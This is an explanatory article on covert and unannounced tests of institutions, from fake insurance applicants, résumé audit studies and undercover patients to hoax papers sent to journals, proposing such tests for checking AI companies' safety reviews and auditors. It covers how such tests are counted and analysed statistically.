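# Unannounced tests of institutions by insiders as a way to find gaps in AI oversight

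## What an unannounced test is and what it measures

An unannounced test checks how an institution screens the cases that reach it. The tester presents staff with a case or visit they do not expect and records what they do. In October 2024 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, tested the federal health insurance marketplace by applying for subsidised cover under four invented identities. The marketplace approved all four, and the government paid about $2,350 a month towards their premiums until the end of the year. For 2025 the auditors applied under twenty invented identities, including the first four. In September 2025 eighteen still had cover, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month, according to GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025). In one case the marketplace wrote that it had confirmed the applicant's income from submitted documents,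 although the auditors had sent none.

Nobody could have learned that from the marketplace's written rules. The companies, evaluators, review boards and regulators that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) also have written rules, and they screen research plans, papers, complaints and models awaiting release. Only a case that the staff believe is real can show whether their screening works on such cases.

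### Kinds of test

The insurance applications were a *covert test*, one in which the people being tested believe they are handling a real case. The broader term *unannounced check* covers any test or inspection whose timing the tester keeps from the people involved, even if they know that such checks happen. For example, a hygiene inspection is an unannounced check if the restaurant owner expects it this year but doesn't know when. If the inspector poses as a diner, it is also a covert test.

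Covert tests take several forms, which overlap. In an *audit study*, researchers send matched fictitious applicants or customers to real organisations and compare how they fare. Two applications might differ only in the name at the top, and the study measures the difference between groups, not the number of errors. A *sting submission* is a deliberately defective application, paper or product that the tester sends to a reviewer to see whether it gets through. A *mystery shopper* poses as an ordinary customer, patient or complainant and records the service. The insurance auditors combined the last two. Their applications were defective by design, and they tried to act as ordinary consumers would, including making phone calls when the website directed them to. An institution can also test itself by putting a known defect, or *seeded flaw*, into its normal flow of work and counting how often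 reviewers catch it.

A *hoax* may use the same fake paper as a sting submission, but the hoaxer means to reveal the trick in public and embarrass the target. One success is enough for that, so the hoaxer has little reason to report failed attempts. A tester who wants a measurement has to count the failures too. The tester may also hold a *debriefing*, which means telling the people who were tested, after the test is over, that it took place, why, and what it found.

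*Agreed red-teaming* is a search for weaknesses in which the tested organisation has accepted the scope, timing and rules. The term came from military war games by way of cybersecurity, where a "red team" plays the attacker. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained in 2025 after a workshop on the subject that in AI it usually means testers trying to make a model produce outputs that it should not. Most of these exercises examine a single model in isolation, so they don't test the people who decide what to do with it. A company could run excellent red-teaming and still have a safety review that approves everything submitted to it.

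### Who authorised the test, and who knew

When security professionals call a test "covert", the client has still agreed to it. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a handbook from the US standards institute, describes covert testing as done without the knowledge of the IT staff "but with the full knowledge and permission of upper management". Some organisations also appoint a trusted third party who can tell the defenders that the attack they have spotted is only a test. ISACA's *Planning for Information Security Testing*, guidance from a professional association of IT auditors, includes the choice between covert and open testing in the rules of engagement, the document that sets a test's terms.

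An employer can thus agree to a test that is kept secret from its staff. Asking who authorised the test and who in the institution knew of it sorts the cases better than a single label does.

| Who authorised it | Who in the institution knew | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| The institution's leaders | Leaders and staff | Open security test; most AI red-teaming |
| The institution's leaders | Leaders only | Covert security test; seeded flaws |
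| A public body with oversight powers | Nobody who handled the case | Government auditors' fictitious applicants |
| The tester's own university or editor | Usually nobody | Audit study; sting submission to a journal |
| Nobody | Nobody but the tester | Employee who tests a colleague's review alone |

Authorisation affects whether a test is legitimate, because it determines who can call the test off and who answers for any harm. The test measures the behaviour of the people who do not know about it. If the leaders know and the staff do not, the result shows how the staff behave, but not how the leaders would treat an unwelcome case, because they knew this one was not real. This is a serious limit for an AI company if those same leaders make the final decision to release a model.

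The word "insider" covers three kinds of tester. An employee tests the company or agency she works for. A member of a profession tests one of its institutions without working there, as when a scientist sends a fake paper to a journal in her field. A government auditor tests an agency from a different government office, or tests a private body that the government oversees. Many famous testers were insiders only in the professional or governmental sense. The congressional auditors did not work for the agency that runs the insurance marketplace or for the ethics boards to which they sent a fictitious study in 2009. The academics who sent flawed patches to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used free operating system, were not its maintainers.

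So most of the record is only indirect evidence of what an AI company's own staff could find. An employee may know which reviewer is overworked and which form nobody reads, while an outsider has to guess. But she is also bound by a contract and a duty of confidentiality, and she could lose her job.

### The bodies that oversee AI

Inside AI companies, safety teams and executives decide whether a model is fit to use or sell. Outside evaluators test the models and, increasingly, the companies' practices. In the United States, an *institutional review board* (IRB) must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Reviewers for AI conferences decide which papers to accept. Regulators apply laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

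Outside evaluation has changed fast. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and companies took part voluntarily. Government institutes in Britain and the United States did better, testing some models before release and finding problems that the developers then fixed. Apollo Research, which does outside evaluations itself, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did.

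In autumn 2026 companies began to host *embedded assessments*, in which an outside evaluator gets employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents in order to review it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends that these reviews run continuously and cover, among other things, how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had started to receive such access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also promised the White House to form an internal safety team and hire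 an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out.

All of these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four levels of assurance and include unannounced inspections only at the top level, which they designed to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors. In January 2026 they judged that level infeasible for the time being, but possibly ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Even then, the company would know that it was subject to inspections, so they would be unannounced but not necessarily covert.

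### Counting misses and false alarms

If a tester sends n defective cases and the screen lets k of them through, the *miss rate* is k/n. The rate depends on what the tester decides to count. GAO reports that one of the twenty insurance applications for 2025 was never completed because the broker stopped replying and the auditors didn't pursue it. The marketplace first approved the other nineteen, then cancelled one because of missing paperwork. The miss rate is 19 out of 19 for first decisions, 19 out of 20 if the broker's failure to reply counts as a safeguard, and 18 out of 20 for cover that lasted until September.

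Small samples leave such figures very loose. Take one miss in three, the result of the 2009 test of ethics boards. The exact 95% interval (statisticians know it as Clopper–Pearson) runs between two values of the true miss rate p:

- At the lower end, one or more misses in three would turn up only 2.5% of the time: 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.025, so p is about 0.8%.
- At the upper end, one miss or none would turn up only 2.5% of the time: (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = 0.025, so p is about 90.6%.

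The result is compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 91%. Eighteen misses in twenty tests narrow the range to about 68% to 99%.

A result with no misses needs the same caution. A screen with miss rate p catches all of n defective cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This "three over n" rule gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate when the screen has missed nothing. If a screen misses none of twenty cases, its miss rate could still be about 15%, and a tester who wants to put the rate below 1% needs about 300 cases without a miss. The rule gives too high a bound for very small samples. After three cases without a miss, it gives 100%, while the exact bound is 63%.

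Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the same computer system applies the same faulty rule to twenty applications, they may be closer to one test than to twenty.

The tester has to send sound cases as well as defective ones and measure the *false alarm rate*, the share of sound cases that the screen wrongly rejects. If every case were defective, a useless screen that rejects everything would have a perfect miss rate of zero. An ethics board that rejects twenty flawed studies has not shown that it can spot flaws if it also rejects twenty good ones.

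The insurance auditors sent no genuine applicants, so their figures measure how often fake applicants were accepted but not how often real ones were turned away. Appleby (2026) reported in *After booting 760K off ACA health plans, the Trump administration adds some* that by October 2026 the administration had removed about 760,000 people from plans under the same insurance law in a drive against fraud, and had then added some back. Not all of them were the "phantoms" that the government had claimed. Officials had earlier told GAO that one of the marketplace's more lenient rules exists so that real people can still enrol after identity theft or a typing error. That leniency also lets some fake applicants through, and the miss rate alone is not enough to judge whether helping real applicants justifies those misses.

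### Possible or common

Getting real insurance for one invented person proves that the failure can happen, but a test that finds no weakness does not prove that there is none. CSET stresses the same point about red-teaming AI models.

Estimating how often a screen fails is a separate matter that depends on how the tester chose the cases. The auditors submitted all four insurance applications for 2024 in October, through a special enrolment period for people on low incomes that officials have since ended. The four were not a random sample, and GAO warns against generalising from them to all enrollees. A confidence interval would not solve this problem, because it accounts for chance variation in sampling but not for the possibility that applications made by another route or at another time of year would have fared differently.

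The choice of targets also determines what the miss rate measures. If a tester sends twenty cases to one marketplace, the miss rate estimates how often that marketplace errs. If the tester sends one case to each of three boards, it estimates what share of boards would approve that case. A tester who picks the three boards because they look lax learns little about other boards.

A miss rate also isn't enough to work out how many bad cases are already inside the system, since that depends on how many arrive. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 applications are fraudulent and that the screen misses 90% of them while approving every honest one. Ninety frauds get through, which is fewer than one in a thousand approvals. To estimate the scale of the problem, the insurance auditors used enrolment records instead of covert tests. They found that over 58,000 of the Social Security numbers that received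 the subsidy in 2023, about 0.42%, matched federal death records, though GAO cautions that those records sometimes include living people by mistake.

For some purposes, it is enough to show that a failure is possible. If an AI company claims that no dangerous change can get past its reviewers, one planted dangerous change that gets past them disproves the claim. Deciding whether to fix or replace the review requires an estimate of how often it fails. To make that estimate, the tester needs many cases, including sound changes, in a sample that resembles the reviewers' ordinary work.

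## Matched applicants and undercover patients

Economists have been sending invented job seekers to real employers for more than fifty years, and they have worked out how to turn such tests into measurements. They turned to these tests because employers know things about applicants that ordinary hiring statistics don't record. If white workers do better than Black workers with the same schooling, the cause could be something the employer saw and the researcher didn't. The first audit studies of hiring tried to avoid this problem by sending pairs of actors to interviews. But no two people are alike, and the actors knew what the study was about, which may have affected their behaviour. A *correspondence study* is an audit study that replaces the actors with written applications and randomly assigns the feature under study to some of them.

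### Building the applications

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, ran the experiment that most later ones copy. They took real résumés, all more than six months old, from two job-search websites and removed the names and contact details. They sorted the résumés into stronger and weaker ones before assigning a race to any of them. To keep the fakes from resembling real applicants in the same city, they used Boston résumés as templates for Chicago, and vice versa, and swapped in local schools and employers.

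Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979 to choose first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, thirty for each name, what race the name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not identify them as Black names, although both are distinctively Black in the birth records.

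Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. For most advertisements, they picked four résumés that fitted the job, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly assigned a Black-sounding name to one résumé in each pair. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own voicemail number, and the researchers counted a callback when an employer phoned or emailed to offer an interview.

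Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. That is about 235 callbacks against 157, a difference of 3.20 percentage points. To see whether luck could have produced it, take the standard error of the difference:

√((0.0965 × 0.9035 + 0.0645 × 0.9355) / 2,435) ≈ 0.0078

The gap is about four times this standard error of 0.78 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.7 to 4.7 points. The formula treats every résumé as an independent trial, although up to four went to the same employer. Counting advertisements instead of résumés avoids that problem. White names did better in 111 advertisements and Black names in 46. If employers had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur in fewer than one in a million experiments.

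Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that a white name helps an applicant about as much as eight extra years of work experience. They acknowledge that they measured only callbacks, not job offers, and that their study left out the many people who find work through friends instead of newspapers and the many Black applicants whose names are not distinctively Black.

### From the average employer to a particular one

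For 83% of the advertisements, no applicant got a callback. An employer who called back only one applicant, who was white, may simply have liked that résumé. The experiment is therefore good evidence about hiring in two cities, but it provides almost no evidence about individual firms, which a regulator would want.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed their experiment to test each firm repeatedly. They chose 108 large companies and tried to find 125 entry-level vacancies at each, all in different counties. They sent most vacancies eight applications, in pairs a day or two apart, with one Black-sounding and one white-sounding name in each pair. In total they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Within thirty days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white-sounding names and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names.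 The proportional gap, about 9%, is much smaller than the 50% gap in the 2004 study. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large firms may be less biased, and note that their applicants got many more replies overall, which shrinks the proportional gap.

The gap varied widely between firms. Some showed little or no gap, while the fifth of firms with the worst records accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Those firms were hard to identify even with so much data. Suppose a firm receives 500 applications of each kind and replies to 24% of them. If the applications were independent, the standard error of its gap would be √(2 × 0.24 × 0.76 / 500), or 2.7 percentage points, which is more than the average gap. Comparing applications for the same job reduces this error but does not remove it.

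Testing many firms at once also increases the chance of false positives. If none of the 108 firms discriminated and each was tested at the usual 5% error rate, about five would still fail by chance. Kline and colleagues therefore controlled the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged firms that are wrongly accused. Holding that rate to 5%, they identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, of which about one is likely to be a mistake. An overseer testing a single institution needs a comparable number of cases or a much larger effect. Few of the covert tests of journals, ethics boards or software projects have had either.

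### Equal averages, unequal spread

In 1993, James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised an objection that randomising the names does not resolve. Neumark (2012) explains it in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* and complains that other researchers had ignored it.

Suppose that an employer invites every applicant whose merit clears a certain bar. The résumé shows only part of that merit, and the employer believes that the hidden part is the same on average for Black and white applicants but varies more among white applicants. If the researcher sends mediocre résumés, only applicants with unusually high hidden merit clear the bar. The more variable group contains more of them, so white applicants get more callbacks. If the researcher sends excellent résumés, only applicants with unusually low hidden merit fall short. The more variable group also contains more of these,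 so the same employer seems to favour Black applicants.

Write x for the merit that the résumé shows, c for the bar, d for any penalty the employer imposes on Black applicants, and σ for the spread of hidden merit in each group. If hidden merit follows a normal distribution, whose cumulative form is Φ, the callback rates are:

- white applicants: Φ((x − c) / σ_W)
- Black applicants: Φ((x − d − c) / σ_B)

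The 2004 callback rates of 9.65% and 6.45% correspond to values of −1.30 and −1.52 inside the brackets. With no penalty (d = 0), σ_B would have to be 1.30/1.52, or 86%, of σ_W to produce these values. A spread 14% narrower among Black applicants would therefore account for the entire gap. A wider spread could hide a real penalty, and Heckman (1998) concluded in *Detecting Discrimination* that audits can err in both directions.

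Neumark addresses this by using differences in résumé quality. An extra unit of visible merit adds 1/σ_W inside the brackets for white applicants and 1/σ_B for Black ones. The ratio of these two effects gives the ratio of the spreads, which lets the researcher solve for d. The 2004 experiment happens to contain the necessary data, because Bertrand and Mullainathan sent stronger and weaker résumés under both kinds of name.

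A rough version of the calculation needs only the published averages. If the spread among Black applicants were 14% narrower, a stronger résumé should have moved them about 17% further than it moved white applicants. Stronger résumés raised callbacks from 8.50% to 10.79% for white names and from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names. On the scale inside the brackets, those increases are about 0.13 and 0.04. This suggests a wider spread among Black applicants, in which case the raw gap understates the penalty. But chance could easily explain the small rise for Black names, so this rough calculation is inconclusive.

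The method also assumes that hidden merit is roughly normally distributed, and that a given credential raises an applicant's merit in the employer's eyes by the same amount whatever name is on the résumé. An employer who doubts a Black applicant's certificates would break the second assumption and produce much the same pattern. Neumark points out that researchers can check this assumption if the résumés vary in several ways, since every credential should give the same ratio if it holds.

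Even if Heckman and Siegelman are right about a given study, the name still changed what happened to an otherwise identical résumé. Their objection casts doubt on whether the gap would have the same size, or even direction, for better or worse résumés. Any covert test whose cases are all equally difficult has this limitation. For example, a safety reviewer might treat two teams alike when a proposal's flaw is obvious but quite differently when it is subtle.

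### Employers that screen with AI

Most large employers now use software for the first round of screening. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that 90% of US employers use AI screening tools (Stanford HAI, 2026). Kline and colleagues found that racial gaps varied little between the companies that supply hiring websites, and inferred that screening algorithms probably did not cause the differences between firms. But they finished their fieldwork in 2021, so this may not hold for the tools employers use now.

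The obvious next step is to covertly test employers that screen with AI, in a way that separates the software's decisions from the recruiters'. Rock's *The Prevalence and Consequences of Algorithms in Hiring* describes such a test. Half of the résumés contain extra text that only a machine would read, so a difference in callbacks would show that a machine had done the sorting. The résumés also vary the applicants' race and sex. The abstract describes this design but gives no results. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) reports a large résumé audit of real employers, but the applications date from 2016 and 2017.

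Two other papers each supply part of what is missing. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) closely follows the design of Kline and colleagues, with 24,024 matched pairs of candidates for 6,006 real job postings, but the candidates went to language models instead of employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) covers about 4.2 million real applications to real employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. According to HR Dive, 26% of Black candidates' applications went to positions where the software's results showed adverse impact, meaning a disparity large enough to attract scrutiny under US discrimination rules. Economists invented matched applicants to rule out differences other than race, but these applicants were real people who had not been matched, so part of the disparity may come from such differences.

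Students have also checked whether New York employers publish the bias audits that a city law requires, but that tested disclosure rather than the screening itself. So far, the evidence on AI screening consists of controlled tests of models and employers' records, which lack controls. A sound covert test would make controlled comparisons on the screening systems employers actually use.

### What doctors know and what they do

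A résumé study compares two groups of applicants without judging who deserved an interview. Researchers who study medical care can also judge whether a response was correct, because for some illnesses the correct response is not in dispute. They use *standardised patients*. *Tuberculosis diagnosis and management in the public versus private sector*, a study from Mumbai, describes them as trained members of the local community who present a scripted illness and memorise what the practitioner does. A typical script is two to three weeks of cough and fever, which should make any doctor suspect tuberculosis. The practitioner passes by ordering a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or by referring the patient to someone who will.

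Many practitioners fail. They may not know what to do, or they may know and not do it. The economist Jishnu Das and colleagues separated these two explanations in Delhi by testing the same practitioners twice. They first sent an undercover patient. Some weeks later, an interviewer openly presented a hypothetical patient, or *vignette*, with the same symptoms and script. The practitioners chose an X-ray or a sputum test 62 percentage points more often for the hypothetical patient than for the undercover one, according to *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*. They also gave the undercover patients more unnecessary medicine than they said they would give the hypothetical one.

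This difference between what people can do when they know they are being examined and what they do in ordinary work is called the *know-do gap*, a term that *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* traces to Das and colleagues. It is measured as the share of correct responses in the open test minus the share in the covert one. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* found that village and township doctors managed 81% of the vignettes correctly, 45 percentage points more than with undercover patients.

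The subtraction also helps to choose a remedy. The Chinese doctors got about 64% of the undercover cases wrong and 19% of the vignettes. If we assume that a doctor who fails the vignette would also fail the undercover case, ignorance explains at most 19 of those 64 percentage points, and more training would not reduce the other 45. Training might do more good for diabetes. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, also from rural China, found that practitioners carried out 27% of the essential questions and examinations for diabetes with undercover patients and only 42% in vignettes, so they did badly even when they knew that someone was watching.

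Awareness of being examined is only one possible reason for the gap between what people know and what they do, because the two tests also differ in other ways. A hypothetical patient does not pay for an X-ray or complain about going home without pills, and the doctor has no queue of patients waiting outside. To isolate the effect of being watched, an experimenter would have to keep everything else the same, as trials comparing announced and unannounced inspections try to do.

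In AI oversight, the equivalent of a vignette is an agreed exercise in which a safety team explains how it would handle a dangerous result. A good answer shows that the team knows what to do. The studies from Delhi and China give reason not to assume that the team would do it during a busy week before a launch, although no one has measured the gap between what AI safety teams know and what they do.

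### Rosenhan's pseudopatients

All of this depends on the tester reporting accurately what happened, and the most famous undercover patients are a warning. In 1973 the Stanford psychologist David Rosenhan published "On Being Sane in Insane Places" in *Science*. According to Undark (2019), he wrote that eight healthy volunteers had gone to psychiatric hospitals complaining of voices that said "thud", "empty" and "hollow", and that twelve hospitals had admitted them on that symptom alone, usually with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. The study shook psychiatrists. In *The Great Pretender*, a review of the book that later challenged the study, the psychiatrist Kaplan (2020) writes that Rosenhan's paper purported to show that psychiatric diagnosis was "effectively useless".

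The journalist Susannah Cahalan looked for Rosenhan's volunteers and published what she found in a 2019 book. Rosenhan had been one of them. He claimed to have made a single, simple complaint, but according to his hospital file, he told the admitting doctor that he had put copper pots over his ears to keep the noise out and that he had thought of suicide. Those statements gave the doctor good reason to admit him. Cahalan could trace only two of the other eight volunteers. One of them, Harry Lando, had found his hospital stay helpful, and Rosenhan left him out of the results. The reason given in a footnote to the paper was that Lando had falsified parts of his personal history.

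It is still unknown whether those six existed. The sociologist Andrew Scull called the findings "almost entirely fictional" in the title of a 2020 article, which appears with other critiques in the *‘Rosenhan fraud’ directory*. The missing people aren't enough to prove that claim, but nobody can now confirm the results either, so they are of little use as a measurement. The design was also weak. Every volunteer reported hallucinations and there was no comparison group, so even a faithful report could not have shown how well the hospitals told sick people from healthy ones.

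Secrecy made Rosenhan's misreporting easy. The hospitals did not know which patients were fake, and he did not name the hospitals in print, so none of them could check his account against its own records. In an open test, the institution has its own record of what happened and a strong incentive to correct the tester's errors. Covert testers have to build in some other check on their reports because the institution can't provide one.

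Several studies took steps to make their results more reliable or easier to check. Kline and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* reuses their data as a baseline. Bertrand and Mullainathan released their data, so Neumark could apply his method to it. *Quality of care for tuberculosis and HIV in the private health sector*, a South African study, used no recordings but relied on a structured interview with each undercover patient straight after the visit. *Use of standardised patients to assess gender differences in quality* reports that an Indian team confirmed that such recall was accurate and that practitioners rarely spotted the fake patients.

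A tester can do all of this without exposing the people tested. Ethics boards at two universities ruled that the résumé audit of 2016 and 2017 was not human subjects research, but the researchers still agreed to keep the employers anonymous. A tester can withhold names from the public and let an editor or an ethics board inspect the full log in confidence. The log has to cover every case the tester sent, including those the tester later left out, with the script, the date and the institution's original reply for each.

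## Fake papers sent to academic journals

Journals put their decisions in writing, so a test of a journal is easier to check than Rosenhan's test of hospitals. An editor who receives a manuscript either rejects it immediately or sends it for *peer review*, in which specialists, usually unpaid, advise on whether to publish it and what to change. Afterward, both the tester and the journal have copies of the editor's letters and the reviewers' reports.

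According to *Sokal Squared Grievance Studies Hoax* (al-Gharbi, 2018), social scientists have sent journals papers under false names since at least 1975. Most of these tests used a fairly large number of papers, included a control group and prevented accepted fakes from being published, but the test that made the method famous did none of these things.

### One parody in one journal

In late 1994, Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, sent the cultural studies journal *Social Text* an essay arguing that quantum gravity, a speculative theory of space and time at the smallest scales, had progressive political implications. The journal published it in the spring of 1996, and Sokal announced almost at once that it was a parody.

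In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal lists some of the nonsense he had planted. He had declared physical reality to be "a social and linguistic construct" and presented the "morphogenetic field", a New Age idea, as a leading theory of quantum gravity. He had linked feminist politics to the axiom of equality in set theory, which states only that two sets are identical if they have the same elements. He says that any physics or mathematics undergraduate should have recognised the spoof.

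The editors of *Social Text* never asked a physicist to review Sokal's essay. According to the encyclopedia article *Sokal affair*, they later explained that theirs was a journal of open intellectual inquiry and that nobody had offered the essay as a contribution to physics. The sociologist Lagerspetz (2020) adds that they had asked for changes, which Sokal refused, and that they wanted a respected physicist in a special issue on dialogue between disciplines. Because the essay was not peer reviewed, Sokal had tested whether the editors would trust a physicist's credentials, rather than whether peer review worked.

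Sokal at first claimed to have shown that parts of the American academic left had become intellectually lazy. One journal's acceptance of one flawed essay can't support that. The exact 95% confidence interval for the rate at which *Social Text* would accept such essays runs from 2.5% to 100%, and it doesn't apply to other journals. Sokal sent no equally flawed essay to a journal in another field, and no sound essay to *Social Text*. From the start, he called the experiment uncontrolled. A year later, in a passage that al-Gharbi quotes, he wrote that "not much can be deduced" from the publication beyond the fact that the editors of one journal had neglected their duty. By then he was calling *Social Text* "rather marginal", although he had introduced it as a leading journal when he revealed the parody.

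### Twenty papers and several ways to count them

In 2017 Peter Boghossian, a philosopher at Portland State University, and James Lindsay, a mathematician, published a nonsense paper about gender in *Cogent Social Sciences*, a journal that charges its authors, after failing to place it in a gender studies journal. Critics, including Sokal, objected that acceptance by a lax journal outside the field showed little about gender studies, and the two men came to accept much of this. With the writer Helen Pluckrose they planned a larger test of what they called "grievance studies", meaning gender studies, critical race theory and related fields. They would send papers almost only to ranked journals, pay no fees, and confess if an editor or reviewer asked whether a paper was a hoax.

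The three testers published their own account, *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018), in Areo, the magazine that Pluckrose edited. They had written twenty papers under invented or borrowed names. When journalists forced them to go public, journals had accepted seven of the papers and published four of those. The testers had given up on six others. Of the remaining seven, one was under its first review at a new journal, two were awaiting a decision after revision, and four had come back from a journal too late for the testers to resubmit them.

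One accepted paper reported invented observations of sexual assault among dogs in Portland dog parks and drew lessons about men. Another proposed a category of bodybuilding for fat bodies, and a third adapted part of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* into feminist theory. The testers believed that a competent reviewer should have objected to ludicrous or unethical theses, conclusions the data did not support, and implausible numbers. For example, the dog park paper claimed that its author had inspected the genitals of almost 10,000 dogs.

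Journals accepted seven of the twenty papers, or 35%, but the testers sent some papers to several journals in turn, and each journal made its own decision. Lagerspetz counted 19 manuscripts, 28 submissions and 21 final decisions in the correspondence that the testers had put online. He also notes that Lindsay once wrote on Twitter that there had been 48 submissions, which seems to include early attempts missing from the project's website.

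| What counts as one test | Number | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A paper that journals accepted or the testers gave up on | 13 | 54% |
| A paper, whatever its fate | 20 | 35% |
| A journal's final decision, as counted by Lagerspetz | 21 | 33% |
| A submission, as counted by Lindsay | 48 | 15% |

The last figure is a minimum, since some submissions were still awaiting a decision. The testers say 80% of the twenty papers reached reviewers, while Lagerspetz says eleven did. A complete log of submissions would settle both figures.

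The testers reported one result that went against them. They first tested whether highly regarded gender studies journals would publish obvious hoaxes, and concluded within a few months that they would not. They then changed their approach, studied the literature and followed reviewers' instructions. Lagerspetz counts 37 reviews, averaging 1,037 words, which together contained 97 suggestions for further reading. In his longer study, *“The Grievance Studies Affair” Project* (2020), he concludes that the boundary between a hoax and a serious paper gradually blurred. By the end, the testers were partly measuring how well they could learn to write in a neighbouring field with expert help.

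It is also unclear how bad the accepted papers were. Lagerspetz classes three of them as empirical and three as theoretical. The seventh was a literary text that a poetry therapy journal accepted without review. The empirical papers rested on invented data, which reviewers have almost no way to detect. Reviewers of the dog park paper asked for more detail about its methods, and the testers supplied it. Similarly, a committee that reads an AI company's safety report can judge whether the conclusions follow from the results, but without access to the underlying records it can't tell whether anyone ran the tests.

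Reviewers could see everything in the theoretical papers, but the papers may have been less absurd than the testers said. In *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, Cole (2023) compared the manuscripts with what the testers later told the press. Two plagiarism checkers found almost no copying in the accepted *Mein Kampf* paper, and most of what it shared with Hitler's chapter was generalities found in any political manifesto. The testers had said that another paper, which no journal accepted, recommended making white students sit in chains, but the text invited students to wear light chains voluntarily, as a simulation. Cole suspects faulty memory rather than deceit. In *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated*, Lindsay, Pluckrose and Boghossian (2021) replied to an earlier critique by Cole. They agreed that "hoaxes" was the wrong word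 for their papers but defended their methods.

Reviewers could hardly have found the main defect in the empirical papers, and scholars disagree about whether the theoretical papers had a serious defect at all. A tester can prevent this dispute by asking independent specialists, before submitting the papers, to confirm that each one contains a flaw that a reviewer ought to catch. Bertrand and Mullainathan took a similar precaution when they asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested.

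The testers said that most scholarship is sound and that they had not shown academia to be corrupt, but they claimed to have found a serious problem of political bias in particular fields. They did not make the comparison with other fields needed to support that claim, for example by sending papers of similar quality, with equally convenient conclusions, to economics or biology journals. Their results show that three determined people could get papers they considered worthless into ranked journals within a year. The journals that accepted the papers were on average less prominent than those that rejected them. Lagerspetz found that the accepting journals had a mean impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's articles, of 0.89, compared with 1.58 for the rejecting journals.

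### Published articles, submitted again

The psychologists Peters and Ceci had run a more informative test decades earlier, on journals in their own field (*Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, 1982). They chose twelve articles by researchers at prestigious American departments, one from each of twelve respected journals that rejected about 80% of submissions. They replaced the authors' names and affiliations with invented ones and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months before.

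A reviewer who knew the recent literature should have recognised the article. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers who handled the twelve papers did. The other nine papers went through full review, and the journals rejected eight, often because reviewers saw serious flaws in the methods.

It is tempting to conclude that the reviewers were prejudiced against unknown authors from unknown institutions. But suppose that the journals paid no attention to names and simply rejected 80% of papers at random. The chance that they would reject at least eight out of nine is:

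0.8⁹ + 9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2 ≈ 0.44

A lottery would produce this result almost half the time. To detect prejudice, Peters and Ceci needed a comparison group of similar papers under prestigious names. They could have given half of the twelve articles invented authors at famous universities, but with only six papers in each group, they could have detected only a very large prejudice.

The result is stronger evidence that acceptance depended on something besides the quality of the paper. If each previously accepted article had even a 50% chance of being accepted again, at least eight of the nine would be rejected only about 2% of the time (10/512). Luck, prejudice or a sense that the findings were no longer new could each explain so many rejections. In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary on the study, Armstrong (1982) drew on his review of research about journals to satirically advise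 authors who want to be published to avoid important problems, surprising results and clear writing.

Because these papers had already passed review, the study also gives some evidence about false alarms, where reviewers wrongly reject sound work. Sokal and the grievance studies team could not measure these. The evidence is limited because a journal with room for a fifth of its submissions has to turn away sound work, so a rejection is not always an error.

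### One flawed paper at 304 journals

In 2013 *Science* published the largest of the four tests, by the biologist and journalist John Bohannon. He sent versions of one fake paper to 304 open-access journals. These journals were free to read and charged authors instead, so they earned money from each paper they accepted. Bohannon invented the paper's author and university, as Haider and Astrom describe.

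The paper reported that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. Unlike the invented dogs in Portland, the errors Bohannon built in were visible on the page, and a reviewer didn't need to be a specialist to find them. According to the text, larger doses had larger effects, but the graph showed the same effect at every dose. Only the treated cells had been bathed in alcohol, which could explain the whole result. In a second experiment, only the treated cells received radiation, which slows growth by itself.

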